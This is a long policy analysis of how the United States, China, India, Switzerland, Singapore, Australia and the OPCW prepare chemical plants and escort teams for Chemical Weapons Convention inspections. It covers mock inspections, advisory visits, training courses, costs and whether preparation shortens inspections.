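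In this example the chemical arrives in 200-kilogram drums, 150 of them each quarter. If about 0.7 kilograms sticks to the inside of each drum, the plant loses roughly 0.1 tonnes a quarter, or 0.4 tonnes over the year. That leaves 0.4 tonnes from the third quarter to explain. The waste log shows that a leaking valve spoiled that amount in August, and the disposal contractor's receipt gives the same weight.

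The person playing the inspector should ask for that receipt and ask how the staff know how much remains in an empty drum. Weighing a few drums would answer the second question. If the staff had started from the missing 0.8 tonnes and picked a residue figure to match, their explanation would be worthless, even though the arithmetic would look the same.

A rehearsal should also check where the declared figure came from. The Bureau of Industry and Security has found that companies sometimes prepare declarations from accounting data, such as sales, when they should use records of what the plant did. This happens most often when staff at a distant head office fill in the forms. At the invented plant, an accountant who subtracted sales from purchases would declare that it had consumed 115 tonnes. The true figure is 130, because the plant also used 15 tonnes from its stock.

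It is also useful to test whether staff can retrieve paper records, because inspectors often want to compare an electronic figure with the original document, which may be in storage elsewhere. After an inspection, the bureau recommends keeping the records that the inspectors reviewed in one place, since different employees may host the next visit. If the site has changed hands and the previous owner kept the old records, the new owner must tell the bureau when notice of an inspection arrives, so that officials can try to obtain them.

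Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs do not need a full balance. Inspectors there spot-check production logs, maintenance records and utility reports to see whether output fits the declared range. A rehearsal there can be much shorter. Someone might choose a month when the log shows a reactor was idle and check whether the steam and electricity bills agree.

### How many visits, and at what cost

By February 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security had made 81 site assistance visits and hosted 67 inspections. More than 640 American sites had to make declarations at the time, so at most about one in eight had received a visit. By November 2008 the bureau had made only three more visits but hosted 33 more inspections, bringing the totals to 84 and 100, according to its *BIS Hosts Ceremony Marking Completion of 100 Industry Inspections* (2008).

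Companies may have felt less need for visits once most Schedule 2 sites had been through a first inspection, and advance teams were still available. The bureau continues to make the visits but does not appear to have published a later total.

Costs are easier to track, because every inspected company must report its own within 90 days. In 2006 the average was about $24,000, 55 per cent below the bureau's 1999 forecast. The bureau attributed part of the difference to good preparation. The average has since fallen to $11,928, including preparation, according to the Commerce Department's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, written for a 2025 renewal of the paperwork rules. Hosting each inspection costs the government another $24,731.

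Preparation may well have saved money, but these averages can't show how much. In 2000 almost all American inspections were first visits to Schedule 2 sites, and by 2005 most were at Schedule 3 sites. A Schedule 2 inspection may last four or five days, while one at an OCPF typically takes two. Costs would have fallen as the mix changed even if no company had prepared better. A fairer test would compare costs at similar sites with and without an assistance visit, and the bureau should have the records to do this.

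In the same document, officials estimate that each inspection takes a company 577 hours. According to a footnote, this figure comes from mock inspections at one Schedule 1 facility and one Schedule 2 facility before the regulations took effect. At the government's assumed rate of $56.52 an hour, 577 hours would cost about $32,600, but the average cost that companies report would cover only about 211 hours. Two rehearsals at demanding sites about a quarter of a century ago are a poor guide to how long a typical inspection takes now.

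In 2008 the bureau also stated that no company had reported losing confidential information in the first 100 inspections. This is encouraging, although a company might not find out that a secret had leaked.

### Who trains the escorts

American escort teams were large at first, typically with six to eight people from the Commerce Department and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, plus an FBI representative required by law. In 2006 the Commerce bureau planned to take over the Pentagon's share of the work and reduce the teams by one or two people. It said it would use the escorting expertise it had gained from five years of working with DTRA.

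Escorts seem to have learned mainly by working alongside experienced colleagues, since the bureau has not published a course for them. They get regular practice. The recent cost estimate is based on 21 inspections a year, compared with five in Britain and 17 in Japan in 2025.

The armed forces have a more formal system, but it prepares them for challenge inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Chemical Weapons Convention Compliance Policy Guidance* (2010), since replaced by later guidance, called for an annual exercise across the Defense Department. DTRA led the planning, paid for the exercise, published a report on it and kept a file of lessons learned. The services took turns leading the exercise, so that none had to do it more than once in three years.

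The same instructions show why officials would want to practise. A general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank would normally lead the host team, and the agencies on it had to reach decisions by consensus. The hosts had to start monitoring the site's exits within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, possibly while still negotiating the site's boundary. They could take up to 108 hours from the landing before giving access inside the final boundary, and the military planned to use all of that time if necessary.

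In August 2018 about 65 people, none of them foreign nationals, took part in an eight-day exercise at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the Army tests defences against chemical agents. DTRA staff played two teams of OPCW inspectors, who searched buildings, took and analysed samples, interviewed staff and reviewed documents, according to the U.S. Army's *Dugway exercise prepares U.S. for chemical treaty challenge* (2018).

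*International Chemical Weapons Convention Treaty tested at JB Charleston* (Salazar, 2019) describes a week-long Air Force exercise in January 2019 at a base in South Carolina. A visiting team of more than 30 treaty specialists practised joining up with local staff who knew the buildings. Exercise controllers wrote the scenarios and introduced problems during the week. Foreign observers attended, including an official from the British national authority.

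Local staff may need such a week more than the specialists do. In a similar exercise at Buckley Air Force Base, the local support team started with little or no knowledge of challenge inspections, according to DVIDS, the American military's news service. The exercise ended with a practice opening briefing.

There seems to be no public account of a commercial plant taking part in exercises like these, although a challenge inspection could be at one. But under the U.S. Code's *Assistance for facilities subject to inspection under Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Defense Department may give technical help to any plant owner who asks, for routine or challenge inspections, if someone reimburses the cost. DTRA has also offered practical exercises to American facilities through a treaty readiness programme. A company that wanted a full rehearsal could therefore have asked the Defense Department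 for one, while the Commerce Department's free visits would help it only with preparation.

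## China, India, Switzerland, Singapore and Australia: drills, advance teams and company courses

American companies get a full rehearsal only if they ask for one, whereas China's national authority organised one itself at a petrochemical plant in 2016. India, Switzerland, Singapore and Australia prepare plants in other ways, and their published descriptions do not mention anyone playing the inspectors.

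| State | Main method | Does anyone play the inspectors? | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Mock inspection at a working plant | Yes | One known drill, in 2016 |
| India | Escorts travel ahead to prepare the plant | None mentioned | Ahead of inspections (22 in 2023) |
| Switzerland | Course for companies | None mentioned | One known course, in September 2025 |
| Singapore | Visits linked to the plant's licence | None mentioned | Before the licence, at later site visits and after notice |
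| Australia | Visit and checklist before the inspection | None mentioned | Before each inspection (about four a year) |

None of the five governments appears to have published what its preparation costs. Under Chinese rules, national, provincial and local governments each pay for their own authorities' work on the treaty from their own budgets. The other four do not seem to have explained who pays.

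### A mock inspection in Urumqi

China had received 508 inspections of civilian industrial sites by the end of 2024, more than any other state, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). But that experience is unevenly spread across the country. *On-site Inspections by OPCW*, a chapter of China's official report for 2016, lists 28 industrial inspections that year. Nine were in Jiangsu, on the east coast, and none were in Xinjiang, in the far west. Without real inspections to learn from, officials in Xinjiang needed some other form of practice.

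*中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, a report by China's National CWC Implementation Office, describes an inspection exercise held on 29 August 2016 at Urumqi Petrochemical, a plant of the state oil company CNPC. A plant representative gave the opening briefing and answered the inspectors' questions. The inspectors then visited the production units, control room, analysis room and repair workshop. They checked annual and monthly reports, operating logs, ledgers and the business licence, and concluded that the plant's activities matched its declaration and that it had no Schedule 1 chemicals.

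The inspectors spoke English and talked to the Chinese escorts through an interpreter. This was useful because staff who have only practised in their own language won't know how long an interpreted answer takes or how easily a technical term is misunderstood. Japan's METI warns plants about such misunderstandings but does not ask them to practise with an interpreter.

About 50 people from local authorities and large companies watched the drill, which may be the closest many of them ever come to an inspection. China declared 1,347 facilities in 2016, so at 28 inspections a year each would be inspected about once in 48 years on average, though Schedule 2 sites are inspected more often. The 28 included seven inspections at Schedule 3 sites and 13 at OCPFs, which add up to the treaty's limit of 20 for those two groups. Inspections of these sites therefore cannot become more frequent, however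 large the Chinese industry grows, but the government could hold as many drills as it liked.

It is hard to judge how demanding the drill was because the implementation office did not report who played the inspectors. Former OPCW inspectors would have known what a real team asks, while the escorts' own colleagues might have been more lenient. Jin Shubo, the senior official who supervised the exercise, said that it had trained the teams and identified problems, but the office did not publish them. The American report on the Akzo trial listed four discrepancies with their causes, so managers elsewhere could look for the same faults in their own plants. The 50 observers in Urumqi may have learned something similar, but managers who were not there could not.

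The audience probably also limited the exercise, because a manager would be unlikely to reveal real trade secrets in front of other companies. The plant's staff may therefore have had little practice in protecting them.

The drill was a better test of the officials. When the national office announced it, the regional office activated its plan for receiving routine inspections and began coordinating the preparations. The national office did not publish how much warning it gave, so the drill may not have shown whether the region could have done this in five days. But a plant can't rehearse coordination alone, and in China it involves many offices. A joint meeting of 17 government bodies coordinates the reception of inspectors at the national level, according to the *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Provinces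 have their own offices, and so do cities and counties in areas with a large chemical industry.

There seems to be no public record of a later Chinese drill. Since then, the government has relied more on legal duties, set out in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (2018), the detailed rules on controlled chemicals that took effect in January 2019. Any company above the treaty's inspection thresholds must prepare to receive inspectors, supply the necessary data, answer questions promptly, open the areas covered by the inspection mandate and cooperate with sampling. It must also give the inspectors and escorts somewhere to work and a means of communication. The local authority handles transport, security and health. A company that refuses or obstructs an inspection can be fined up to 30,000 yuan, roughly a fifth of the German maximum.

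In 2019 Xinjiang's Department of Industry and Information Technology forwarded these rules to its local offices and told them to have companies draw up plans for receiving an inspection. It noted that the region's many small and medium-sized companies were widely scattered and unevenly equipped. A written plan costs much less than a drill with 50 observers. But a small company with no experience of inspections is the least likely to notice that its plan would fail, for example because it names a manager who has left.

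### India's advance teams and written duties

India had hosted 383 inspections by 18 June 2024, 217 of them at OCPFs, according to *Verification*, by India's National Authority CWC. It received only 26 in the nine years from 1997 to 2005, then 12 in 2006 alone. The annual number peaked at 27 in 2013 and was 22 in both 2022 and 2023, more than Japan received in 2025 and over four times as many as Britain did.

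The authority's manual for new escorts, *Chemical Industry Inspections*, is undated but seems to come from about 2006, when the number of inspections quadrupled. An office that hosts three inspections a year can train a newcomer by taking him along. When it suddenly has to host 12, it may need several new escorts before the experienced ones have had time to teach them, and a manual becomes more useful. It gives the escort team five duties:

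- Ensure that the inspection goes smoothly and satisfactorily.
- Arrange the inspectors' reception, customs clearance, transport and accommodation, and organise the inspection at the plant.
- Keep the inspection within its mandate and the treaty.
- Protect the plant's confidential information and interests.
- Clear up any doubts and ambiguities that arise.

Indian law also requires escorts to clear up doubts. Under the CWC Act of 2000, an "enforcement officer" must accompany the inspectors, observe their work and provide the clarifications they need to resolve an ambiguity. The manual identifies this officer with the treaty's escort. If a plant manager gives a confusing answer, the escort therefore has to help sort it out rather than wait to see whether the inspectors notice, and he needs to understand the plant well enough to do so.

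This can conflict with protecting the plant's secrets, most obviously when inspectors ask to enter a building outside the areas they normally check. At a Schedule 2 site, the escort first checks whether India and the OPCW have a facility agreement, which sets out where inspectors may go. If there is none, he considers the request using the OPCW's model agreement and the rules on managed access, and negotiates any protection the plant needs. At a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF, inspectors can enter other parts of the site only if both sides agree. If they cannot resolve the doubt, the inspectors record it in their report and the authority deals with it later.

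The manual has at least one serious mistake. Its main text correctly gives a Schedule 2 inspection at least 48 hours' notice and up to 96 hours on site, but a summary table at the back gives *at most* 48 hours for both. An escort who relied on the table could tell inspectors to finish two days early, and the plant might release its staff too soon. In a practice inspection, someone playing an inspector would probably have objected and exposed the mistake.

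The advance team works with plant staff mainly on the opening briefing. Besides the usual subjects, the briefing covers what kinds of records the plant keeps and where it keeps them, and it ends with a question-and-answer session.

One of the plant's own staff gives the briefing. If officials drafted most of it, the presenter may not understand a diagram well enough to answer questions about it. The advance team could check this by asking him a few questions the day before. The authority does not describe doing this, though escorts who have sat through many briefings would know what to ask.

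Long distances make it harder for the same officers to prepare a plant and meet the inspectors. According to the manual, Delhi is the only point of entry, and the escorts have 12 hours to get the inspectors from there to any plant in the country. Officers preparing a plant in the far south would have to fly back to check equipment at Delhi airport. The authority therefore has to either use two groups of escorts or end the preparation early. A Schedule 2 site gets only two days' notice, so ending early would leave very little time at the plant.

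The authority appoints the escorts but does not appear to have published how it chooses them or what qualifications they need. The manual is only an introduction, and new officers have to study the treaty, the Indian Act and the OPCW's handbook on declarations separately. The authority has also posted the OPCW's *Call for Applications for an Online Training Course* (2023), which advertised a course of nearly four weeks on declarations and inspections. India has more than 20 inspections a year, so it could often send new escorts out with experienced ones, but whether it does so systematically is not public.

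### What Swiss companies learn about answering questions

Switzerland receives only two to four inspections a year, so few companies can learn from their own. At the September 2025 course, SECO and Spiez Laboratory gave companies a talk on the law, the inspectors' aims, the procedure and some statistics. It ended with impressions from past inspections, which may have been the most useful part for someone who had never met an inspector. The talk's agenda doesn't include a mock inspection. At the OPCW's course in Malaysia, by contrast, Indian Chemical News reported that participants played the inspectors at a working plant.

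In the slides, the Swiss officials advise staff to be polite and honest and to support what they say with documents. They call inspectors "neither enemies nor friends" and tell staff to explain only what the inspectors ask about, with "no storytelling".

If an inspector asks why a reactor has a glass lining, "The process uses hydrochloric acid" is a complete answer, and the inspector can check it against the process diagram. If the engineer adds that a customer wanted a purer product and that the company hopes to sell it to others next year, he reveals a commercial plan. He also mentions a product that may not be in the declaration, so the inspector now has to ask about it.

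The Swiss advice makes more sense for replies to individual questions than for the opening briefing. It could do harm if staff applied it to the whole visit. For example, a plant that waited to be asked about a lawful but undeclared stock would go against the British advice to list such stocks in the briefing.

Staff who are unsure about a document should show it to the escorts first, so that the escorts can pick out the relevant information. For instance, an inspector may ask for a reactor's output in March when the only record is a report that also lists customers and prices. The employee takes it to an escort, who suggests covering the customer and price columns. This protects the company and gives the inspector the figure, although a company could also use the same step to hold back evidence. It also takes time, and an inspector who sees escorts check every file may start to wonder why.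 A company that sorted its records before the inspection would rarely need to sort them in front of the inspectors.

The Swiss team has three to five escorts, drawn from SECO, Spiez Laboratory and the defence ministry's international relations staff, so one can read a document while the others stay with the inspectors.

The officials also tell companies that better preparation shortens an inspection. The German government made the same argument for its record-keeping rules, and the Swiss slides don't give figures for it either. Switzerland has so few inspections, at different types of site, that it would need many years to collect a useful comparison. The claim is plausible for the records check, where an inspector has to wait for every missing file. It is less obviously true of the site tour, because preparation doesn't reduce the number of buildings.

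### Preparation before the licence

Before granting a licence, officials in Singapore visit every applicant to check the information in the application and explain what preparations an OPCW inspection would require, according to Singapore Customs' *Inspections*. They explain these preparations again on later site visits, when they check that the plant is complying with its licence and has declared its activities accurately. Once notice of an inspection arrives, they visit again to confirm that the plant is ready and to answer questions.

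The early visit has an advantage over later ones because the company can still decide how to keep its records. It can design batch sheets that can be added up into monthly and yearly totals, and record every product as the weight of the pure chemical from the first day. The company also has a good reason to listen, since it wants the licence.

But officials can test little at that stage. A new plant has no production figures to trace, and the people who will meet the inspectors may not work there yet. The later site visits are therefore important, especially because officials can then compare real records with the declaration. Officials also use these visits to check compliance, so a manager may hesitate to admit mistakes to them, as in a German audit.

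China makes preparation a condition of licensing. Under the 2018 rules, a company that wants to produce Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals, or organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, must show that it can meet the Convention's requirements. The provincial authority sends experts to assess the company on site, using a standard form. The permit lasts five years, and the company must meet the same conditions to renew it.

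The rules do not define this ability, so the assessment depends heavily on the form and on the experts who fill it in. The experts could just check that the company has a written plan. They could also pick a month, ask for the production records and time how long the staff take to find them. That test would make the renewal a short rehearsal every five years, at plants that might otherwise wait decades for an inspection.

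### Two escorts in Australia

Australia uses fewer escorts than Switzerland or Britain. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, part of the foreign ministry, usually sends two officials to accompany two or three inspectors, according to its *Inspection Information for Producers and Users of Chemicals*. The officials visit the plant beforehand to advise on the briefing, settle the arrangements and explain the procedure. The plant's staff prepare and give the briefing, lead the tour, provide records and answer questions.

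Plant staff do much of this work in other countries too, but two escorts can give them less help if they get into difficulty. If the inspectors split into two groups, each group needs one escort and one person from the plant. An escort must also attend every formal interview. If one group is touring the storage tanks while the other interviews a shift supervisor, neither escort is free to telephone the capital about a disputed request or to look through a doubtful document, as the Swiss advise. The plant therefore has to settle more of its questions before the inspectors come.

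The office's checklist partly reflects this. Staff should know the purpose of the inspection and what the office and the inspectors each do. Plant managers and keys need to be available for every relevant area. The briefing should explain how the plant collects and records its production data, which prepares the inspectors for the records check. For that check, the office tells Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs to have monthly production records for the previous year and daily records for whichever months the inspectors choose.

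Australia's advice on secrets is quite different from Britain's. The Australian checklist tells plants to remove sensitive material from offices and to cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment. Despite the British objections to routine covering, doing it in advance saves a small escort team from negotiating over each item, provided the plant has correctly identified what is sensitive. Covering too much, such as half a control room, would create more negotiations than it avoided.

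When the office wrote its guide, Australia had averaged about four inspections a year since 1997. The inspectors verified the declared information every time and left no issues requiring further attention. This suggests that an ordinary inspection does not need an escort team as large as the early American ones. It is weaker evidence about difficult inspections, because the office describes none.

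The guide is also old. Though undated, it was written before the OPCW began taking samples at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. Inspectors have since taken samples at British OCPFs. The Australian checklist includes calibrating the plant's own instruments and having trained operators available for an inspection with sampling. Two escorts would still have to watch the sampling, the analysis, the tour and the records check, so the office would probably need to send more people or ask the inspectors to do these tasks one at a time.

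## The OPCW's courses for escorts and national authorities

The OPCW trains many of the officials who will later host its inspectors. It depends on these officials because an inspection team may have only 24 hours at a plant, and the host provides the transport, keys and files. The OPCW's then Director-General said in *Opening Remarks by Director-General OPCW, Ahmet Üzümcü* (2016), a speech to trainee escorts in Doha, that national authorities need to understand the inspection procedures before they can give inspectors suitable help. At the time, 83 of the 192 member states had declared sites, and many of those 83 presumably received inspectors too rarely to learn the procedures from experience.

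Most of the courses also cover declarations. The OPCW's *Call for Nominations for a Training Course for Representatives of National Authorities* (2017) aims to reduce errors in declarations and give states practical help in training escorts. The two subjects are connected because if an official mistakenly declares a plant that only blends chemicals made elsewhere, the OPCW may send a team to a site it had no reason to visit.

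A course reaches few people directly. The escort course of September 2014 had 21 participants from 18 states, according to the OPCW's *International Training for National Authorities in Receiving CWC Inspections* (2014). The OPCW has therefore looked for people who will pass the training on. Its *Call for Nominations for a Training Course for National Authorities* (2013) asked states to send officials who took part in inspections and could train others afterwards. By 2017 nominees had to supply a plan for repeating the training at home.

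India's national authority circulates the OPCW's calls along with its own rules. Course participants must send the authority a report within a week of returning and share what they learned with their employer. The authority gives preference to government staff who work on the treaty and to people from Schedule 2 and 3 plants. More than half of India's inspections have been at OCPFs, so staff from the plants that inspectors visit most often get lower priority. But Schedule 2 plants get less notice of an inspection and have to produce more records.

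### The escort courses in The Hague and Doha

The OPCW's *Call for Nominations for a Training Course for National Authorities* (2015) sets out a four-day escort course in The Hague hour by hour. After a day and a half of talks and short exercises, participants had 90 minutes to prepare an inspection from both sides. For the inspection team, they would collect information about the plant, examine its declaration and draft an inspection plan. For the escort team, they would check the mandate, the inspectors' identities and the equipment, and prepare the opening briefing.

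The next morning, the group was due at a Huntsman chemical plant in Rotterdam. In less than four hours, participants would act out the arrival at the airport, hold the briefing, tour the site, draw up a plan and conduct the inspection. A real briefing alone can take three hours, so they could do only a little of each stage. They would then practise the inspectors' report writing by describing the plant and reviewing its records. The last day included a visit to the OPCW's equipment store, where participants could see the kind of equipment they would have to check at the airport.

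The OPCW also held two three-day escort courses at a regional training centre in Doha, in October 2015 and October 2016. The first had 53 participants from 17 Asian states, with interpretation in English and Arabic, according to the OPCW's *Training of Inspection Escorts in Asia held in Qatar* (2015). After two days of lectures, participants spent the third day on a mock inspection at a Qatar Petrochemical Company plant, designed to give them experience of both conducting and receiving an inspection. Unless the organisers split the group into many small teams, most of the 53 must have spent much of that day watching.

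The OPCW (2016) lists, for the second Doha course, mock inspections and exercises on what happens before and after an inspection, but does not report how many people attended.

### Three hours of rehearsal online

In 2021 the OPCW taught declarations and inspections in a six-week online course, the *Training Course on Fulfilling Declarations and Inspections Obligations under Article VI*. Article VI is the part of the treaty that covers permitted uses of chemicals. Participants spent most of the six weeks studying alone. The OPCW planned one three-hour live session on declarations and another on inspections. The inspection session had to include a mock inspection, a discussion and questions. Each session was planned to run twice, in the European morning and evening, so that participants in both Mongolia and Peru could attend at a reasonable hour.

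| Course | Length | Participants | Practice | Evaluation or follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doha, October 2015 | 3 days | 53 from 17 states | One-day mock inspection at a plant | Participants said the exercise was useful |
| Online, March to April 2021 | 6 weeks | 55 from 31 states | Mock inspection within a three-hour session | Certificate only after a report on an action plan |
| Online, February 2022 | 3 weeks | 77 from 34 states | Live sessions with OPCW experts | None reported |
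| Online, April to May 2022 | 3 weeks | 19 from 12 states | Two live sessions with OPCW experts | None reported |
| Kuala Lumpur, 2026 | 3 days | 33 from 11 states | Mock inspection at a working plant | None reported |

Online courses can reach more states. The OPCW (2022) counted 34 states at its February course, twice as many as in Doha, but a later OPCW report (2022) lists only 12 at the next course. Online courses also save money on travel and accommodation. For in-person courses, the OPCW covers these costs for a limited number of participants, and other states have to pay for their own.

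An escort can learn some of the job online, such as reading a mandate and deciding whether a request falls within it. But an online session doesn't give escorts practice on a physical site, where they may pass a tank that is missing from the site plan or have to keep two groups of inspectors in sight. The 2024 course had the same online format, with one three-hour session for the mock inspection and questions.

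### Malaysia in 2026

*Statement by H.E. Dato’ Roseli Abdul, Permanent Representative of Malaysia* (Abdul, 2026), delivered to the OPCW's Executive Council in March 2026, announced a course for South-East Asian states from 22 to 24 April. Indian Chemical News later reported that participants came from across Asia and beyond, and that this was the OPCW's first in-person course on the subject since 2022. At the plant, participants reviewed declarations, dealt with the staff and managed the inspection as it progressed.

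The courses had already put hosts in the inspectors' place in 2014, when participants conducted a mock inspection at the Huntsman plant. In 2018 the OPCW took 37 people from 31 states to a LyondellBasell plant in Rotterdam for another mock inspection, in the first of these courses to admit people from industry (OPCW, 2018).

In Malaysia, the OPCW tried for the first time to group states with similar chemical industries and inspection duties. The 2018 course had included India, which has hosted hundreds of inspections, as well as Fiji and Grenada, small island states with far less industry. An official from a country with two small plants probably has little use for advice on coordinating 20 inspections a year.

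But similar states may also share the same gaps. The OPCW's *Call for Nominations for a Training Course for States Parties* (2019), for a course planned in Manila in March 2020, cites South-East Asia's uneven experience as a reason to bring the region's states together. Officials who had hosted many inspections could tell the others what to expect. The OPCW could combine the two approaches by grouping states by industry and putting at least one experienced host in each group.

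### How the OPCW checks what participants learned

Raja Subramaniam, a senior official in Malaysia's national authority, called the 2026 course particularly valuable, but his government hosted it, so his praise is weak evidence of what participants learned. The plan for the Manila course was more informative because it included a quiz before the course, another after it, and 45 minutes to discuss the mock inspection. A quiz can test whether an official knows that an OCPF gets at least five days' notice, but not whether he would object politely when an inspector asks for an irrelevant document.

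The 2021 course went further by having participants assess their own situation beforehand and finish with an action plan for problems in their country. The OPCW (2021) said they would receive a certificate only if they later reported what they had done about those problems. This gave them a reason to make changes after they got home, though they reported on their own progress. For the 2024 course, applicants had to write an action plan before they started and explain how they would measure the course's effect.

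The OPCW could measure part of the courses' effect. It receives every state's declarations, so it could count the errors in the years before and after a state's official attended a course. It would need to compare the change with that in states that sent nobody, because declarations may improve anyway as software gets better. The OPCW does not appear to have published such a comparison.

### What an escort learns by playing the inspector

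An escort at a real inspection sees what the inspectors ask for but not how they decided to ask for it. According to Üzümcü, the Doha mock inspection was meant to show participants how the OPCW plans an inspection, sets its objectives and decides what it should produce. The report-writing exercises in The Hague are more practical, because trainees learn what evidence an inspector needs to write each sentence.

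Suppose a trainee playing an inspector has to confirm how much a plant produced last year. The manager gives a total from memory, and when the trainee asks for the monthly reports, the manager says they are confidential. As an escort, the trainee might have accepted this as the company's right, but now it leaves him with an unsupported figure and perhaps half an hour to go. The next time he escorts a team, he is more likely to suggest covering the customers' names and handing over the reports.

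An escort who has planned a search for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals may be better at explaining to plant staff why an inspector is asking a question.

However, playing the inspector doesn't give an escort practice in hosting. The trainee in the example never had to persuade the manager, negotiate over a covered machine or decide whether a request went beyond the mandate. The OPCW may have noticed this. Its *Call for Nominations for a Training Course for Representatives of National Authorities* (2016) says that participants in the March 2016 course would spend the two hours after the mock inspection on the inspectors' report. The 2017 programme gave those two hours to the host's work, from acknowledging the notice and meeting the team at the airport to dealing with the plant's representatives.

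The most useful exercise would probably be to play one short scene twice, swapping roles in between. The trainee who wanted the monthly reports in the first round would play the escort in the second and have to get them from the manager. This takes about half an hour and could work online, with one participant playing the manager and a few invented documents.

Managed access is harder to practise on such a visit. A plant that admits foreign officials, and since 2018 sometimes staff from other companies, has good reason to keep them away from its real secrets. Trainees would therefore see little of the negotiation that a sensitive room requires, unless the organisers treated an ordinary room as secret, as the British did at their depots.

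### Inspecting former pupils

Training the people who host its inspections could compromise the OPCW's independence. In 2021 the teachers included experts from its Inspectorate Division, which employs the inspectors. A former pupil might later escort one of them on an inspection. The inspector might be too friendly, or reluctant to report that a state they had helped train was badly prepared. A dishonest host could also use the course to learn what to hide.

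The courses carry little risk of giving away secrets because the procedures are public. As Üzümcü told the escorts in Doha, the treaty's verification annex sets out the aims of each type of inspection and the procedures that teams follow. Japan's manual for plants also lists the questions inspectors are likely to ask. Inspectors keep their main advantage, which is that they choose the months and batches to check only after they arrive. A plant that knows they will pick a month still doesn't know which one to falsify, though it could try to falsify them all.

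Friendliness is a more serious problem. An inspector who once taught the escort may be inclined to accept a vague explanation for half a tonne of missing material, and the Director-General's mandate does not specify how hard he should press. The mandate does prevent him from dropping one of the inspection's aims because he likes the escort. He also works with at least one colleague, and the final report comes from The Hague.

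The OPCW could bar instructors from inspecting any state whose officials they had recently taught. The course announcements do not mention such a rule, and it would make inspections harder to staff. The 2021 participants came from 31 states, including China and India, which together receive a large number of inspections. An inspector who taught for one afternoon would be barred from inspecting all 31. It would be easier to make sure that no team consists entirely of the escort's former teachers, and to keep instructors away from plants where they have led a mock inspection.

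States can also teach each other. Dutch officials have helped with several OPCW courses. In June 2024, Malaysian officials led by Subramaniam spent a week in Colombo with their Sri Lankan counterparts under an OPCW mentorship programme, according to the Sri Lankan Ministry of Defence's *Chemical Weapons Convention mentorship program* (2024). The Malaysian officials know from experience how to host an inspection, and they have no conflict of interest because they will not be inspecting Sri Lankan plants for the OPCW. They know less about how inspectors plan a visit and weigh the answers they get, and the OPCW is best placed to teach that.

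## What the national practices share, and whether preparation works

National authorities pass on their practices through courses and mentoring, and those practices have become much alike. The table excludes the trials of 1988 to 1992 and includes a mock inspection only where a document describes one.

| State | Main preparation | When | Advice or duty | Escort team | Documented mock inspection |
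|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Preliminary visit, written guide | When a Schedule 2 or 3 site becomes liable to inspection; at OCPFs on request, after notice | Advice | 3 | Challenge inspections only |
| Japan | Manual, readiness survey, visit | Survey before notice at Schedule 2 sites; visit after notice | Advice | No figure | Laboratory analysis only |
| Germany | Record-keeping rules, audits | All year | Duty, with fines | No figure | None |
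| United States | Site assistance visit, advance team | Before notice; after notice | Voluntary | 6 to 8 at first, plus the FBI | Two plants before the regulations took effect; military exercises since |
| China | Licensing assessment, reception plan | Before the permit and at each renewal | Duty | No figure | One plant, in 2016 |
| India | Advance team of escorts | Before the inspectors arrive | Organised by the authority | No figure | None |
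| Switzerland | Company course | Separate from any inspection | Advice | 3 to 5 | None |
| Singapore | Visits by officials | Before the licence, on later site visits, after notice | Part of licensing | No figure | None |
| Australia | Visit and checklist | Before the inspection | Advice | 2 | None |

Most of these programmes share the same basic steps. Somebody checks the declaration against the site before the inspectors do. The plant prepares its opening briefing with official help and organises its records so that a yearly total can be traced to single months or batches. The company decides what is secret early enough to discuss it. Several states also want one named person in charge at the plant.

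This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all nine states prepare for the same inspectors under the same treaty, and their officials can use the same OPCW outlines and attend the same courses. Nine offices working from one model would agree on it even if part of it were useless. All nine also stop short of a full rehearsal. American officials listen to the plant's presenter, which is a partial rehearsal, but officials elsewhere seem mostly to correct the documents.

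The national practices differ mainly in timing and in whether they are compulsory. Help can improve a company's record-keeping only if it comes before notice of an inspection. A legal duty covers firms that would never ask for advice, whereas an American site assistance visit goes only to companies careful or worried enough to request one.

### Does better preparation shorten inspections?

The UK government tells companies that a thorough opening briefing could help inspectors finish sooner. German and Swiss officials make similar claims, but none of the three gives a figure. Their experience is some evidence, since an escort who has waited an hour for a missing invoice knows what caused the delay. But escorts rarely see the same plant inspected both with and without preparation, so it is hard for them to judge how much time preparation saves.

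The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) and its report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025) give worldwide figures. Both count "inspector days", so three inspectors working for three days make nine. The averages and percentages below are calculated from the published totals.

| | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry inspections | 241 | 200 |
| Inspector days per Schedule 2 inspection | 23.4 | 18.0 |
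| Inspector days per Schedule 3 inspection | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Inspector days per OCPF inspection | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Inspections with an issue requiring further attention | 13 (5%) | 11 (6%) |
| Inspections that led to requests for better declaration data | 180 (75%) | 108 (54%) |
| Inspections of sites that turned out not to qualify | 5 | 3 |

Inspections of Schedule 2 sites took 23 per cent fewer inspector days in 2024 than in 2018, and inspections of OCPFs took 15 per cent fewer. Better preparation might have contributed, but so might smaller teams. Sending two inspectors instead of three would cut inspector days by a third even if the visit lasted just as long.

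The OPCW has also changed its own methods. In September 2016 it introduced new report templates for scheduled-chemical sites, which it says have reduced the time on site. In 2024 it revised its templates again and improved the inspectors' software. A plant manager could easily credit his own preparations for a quicker inspection that was due to these changes.

The issues that inspectors record are also hard to interpret. Issues requiring further attention arose at 19 industry inspections in 2012 (OPCW, 2013), 19 in 2016 (OPCW, 2017) and 23 in 2017 (OPCW, 2018). The rate was between about 8 and 10 per cent in those years and improved to nearer 5 per cent in 2018 and 2024. But these issues mostly concern mistakes in a declaration that the plant submitted months earlier. An official who visits a week before the inspectors can help staff explain such a mistake but is too late to prevent it. Such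 a visit also comes too late to prevent requests for better declaration data, which seem to have become less common too, although the two reports describe that category in different words.

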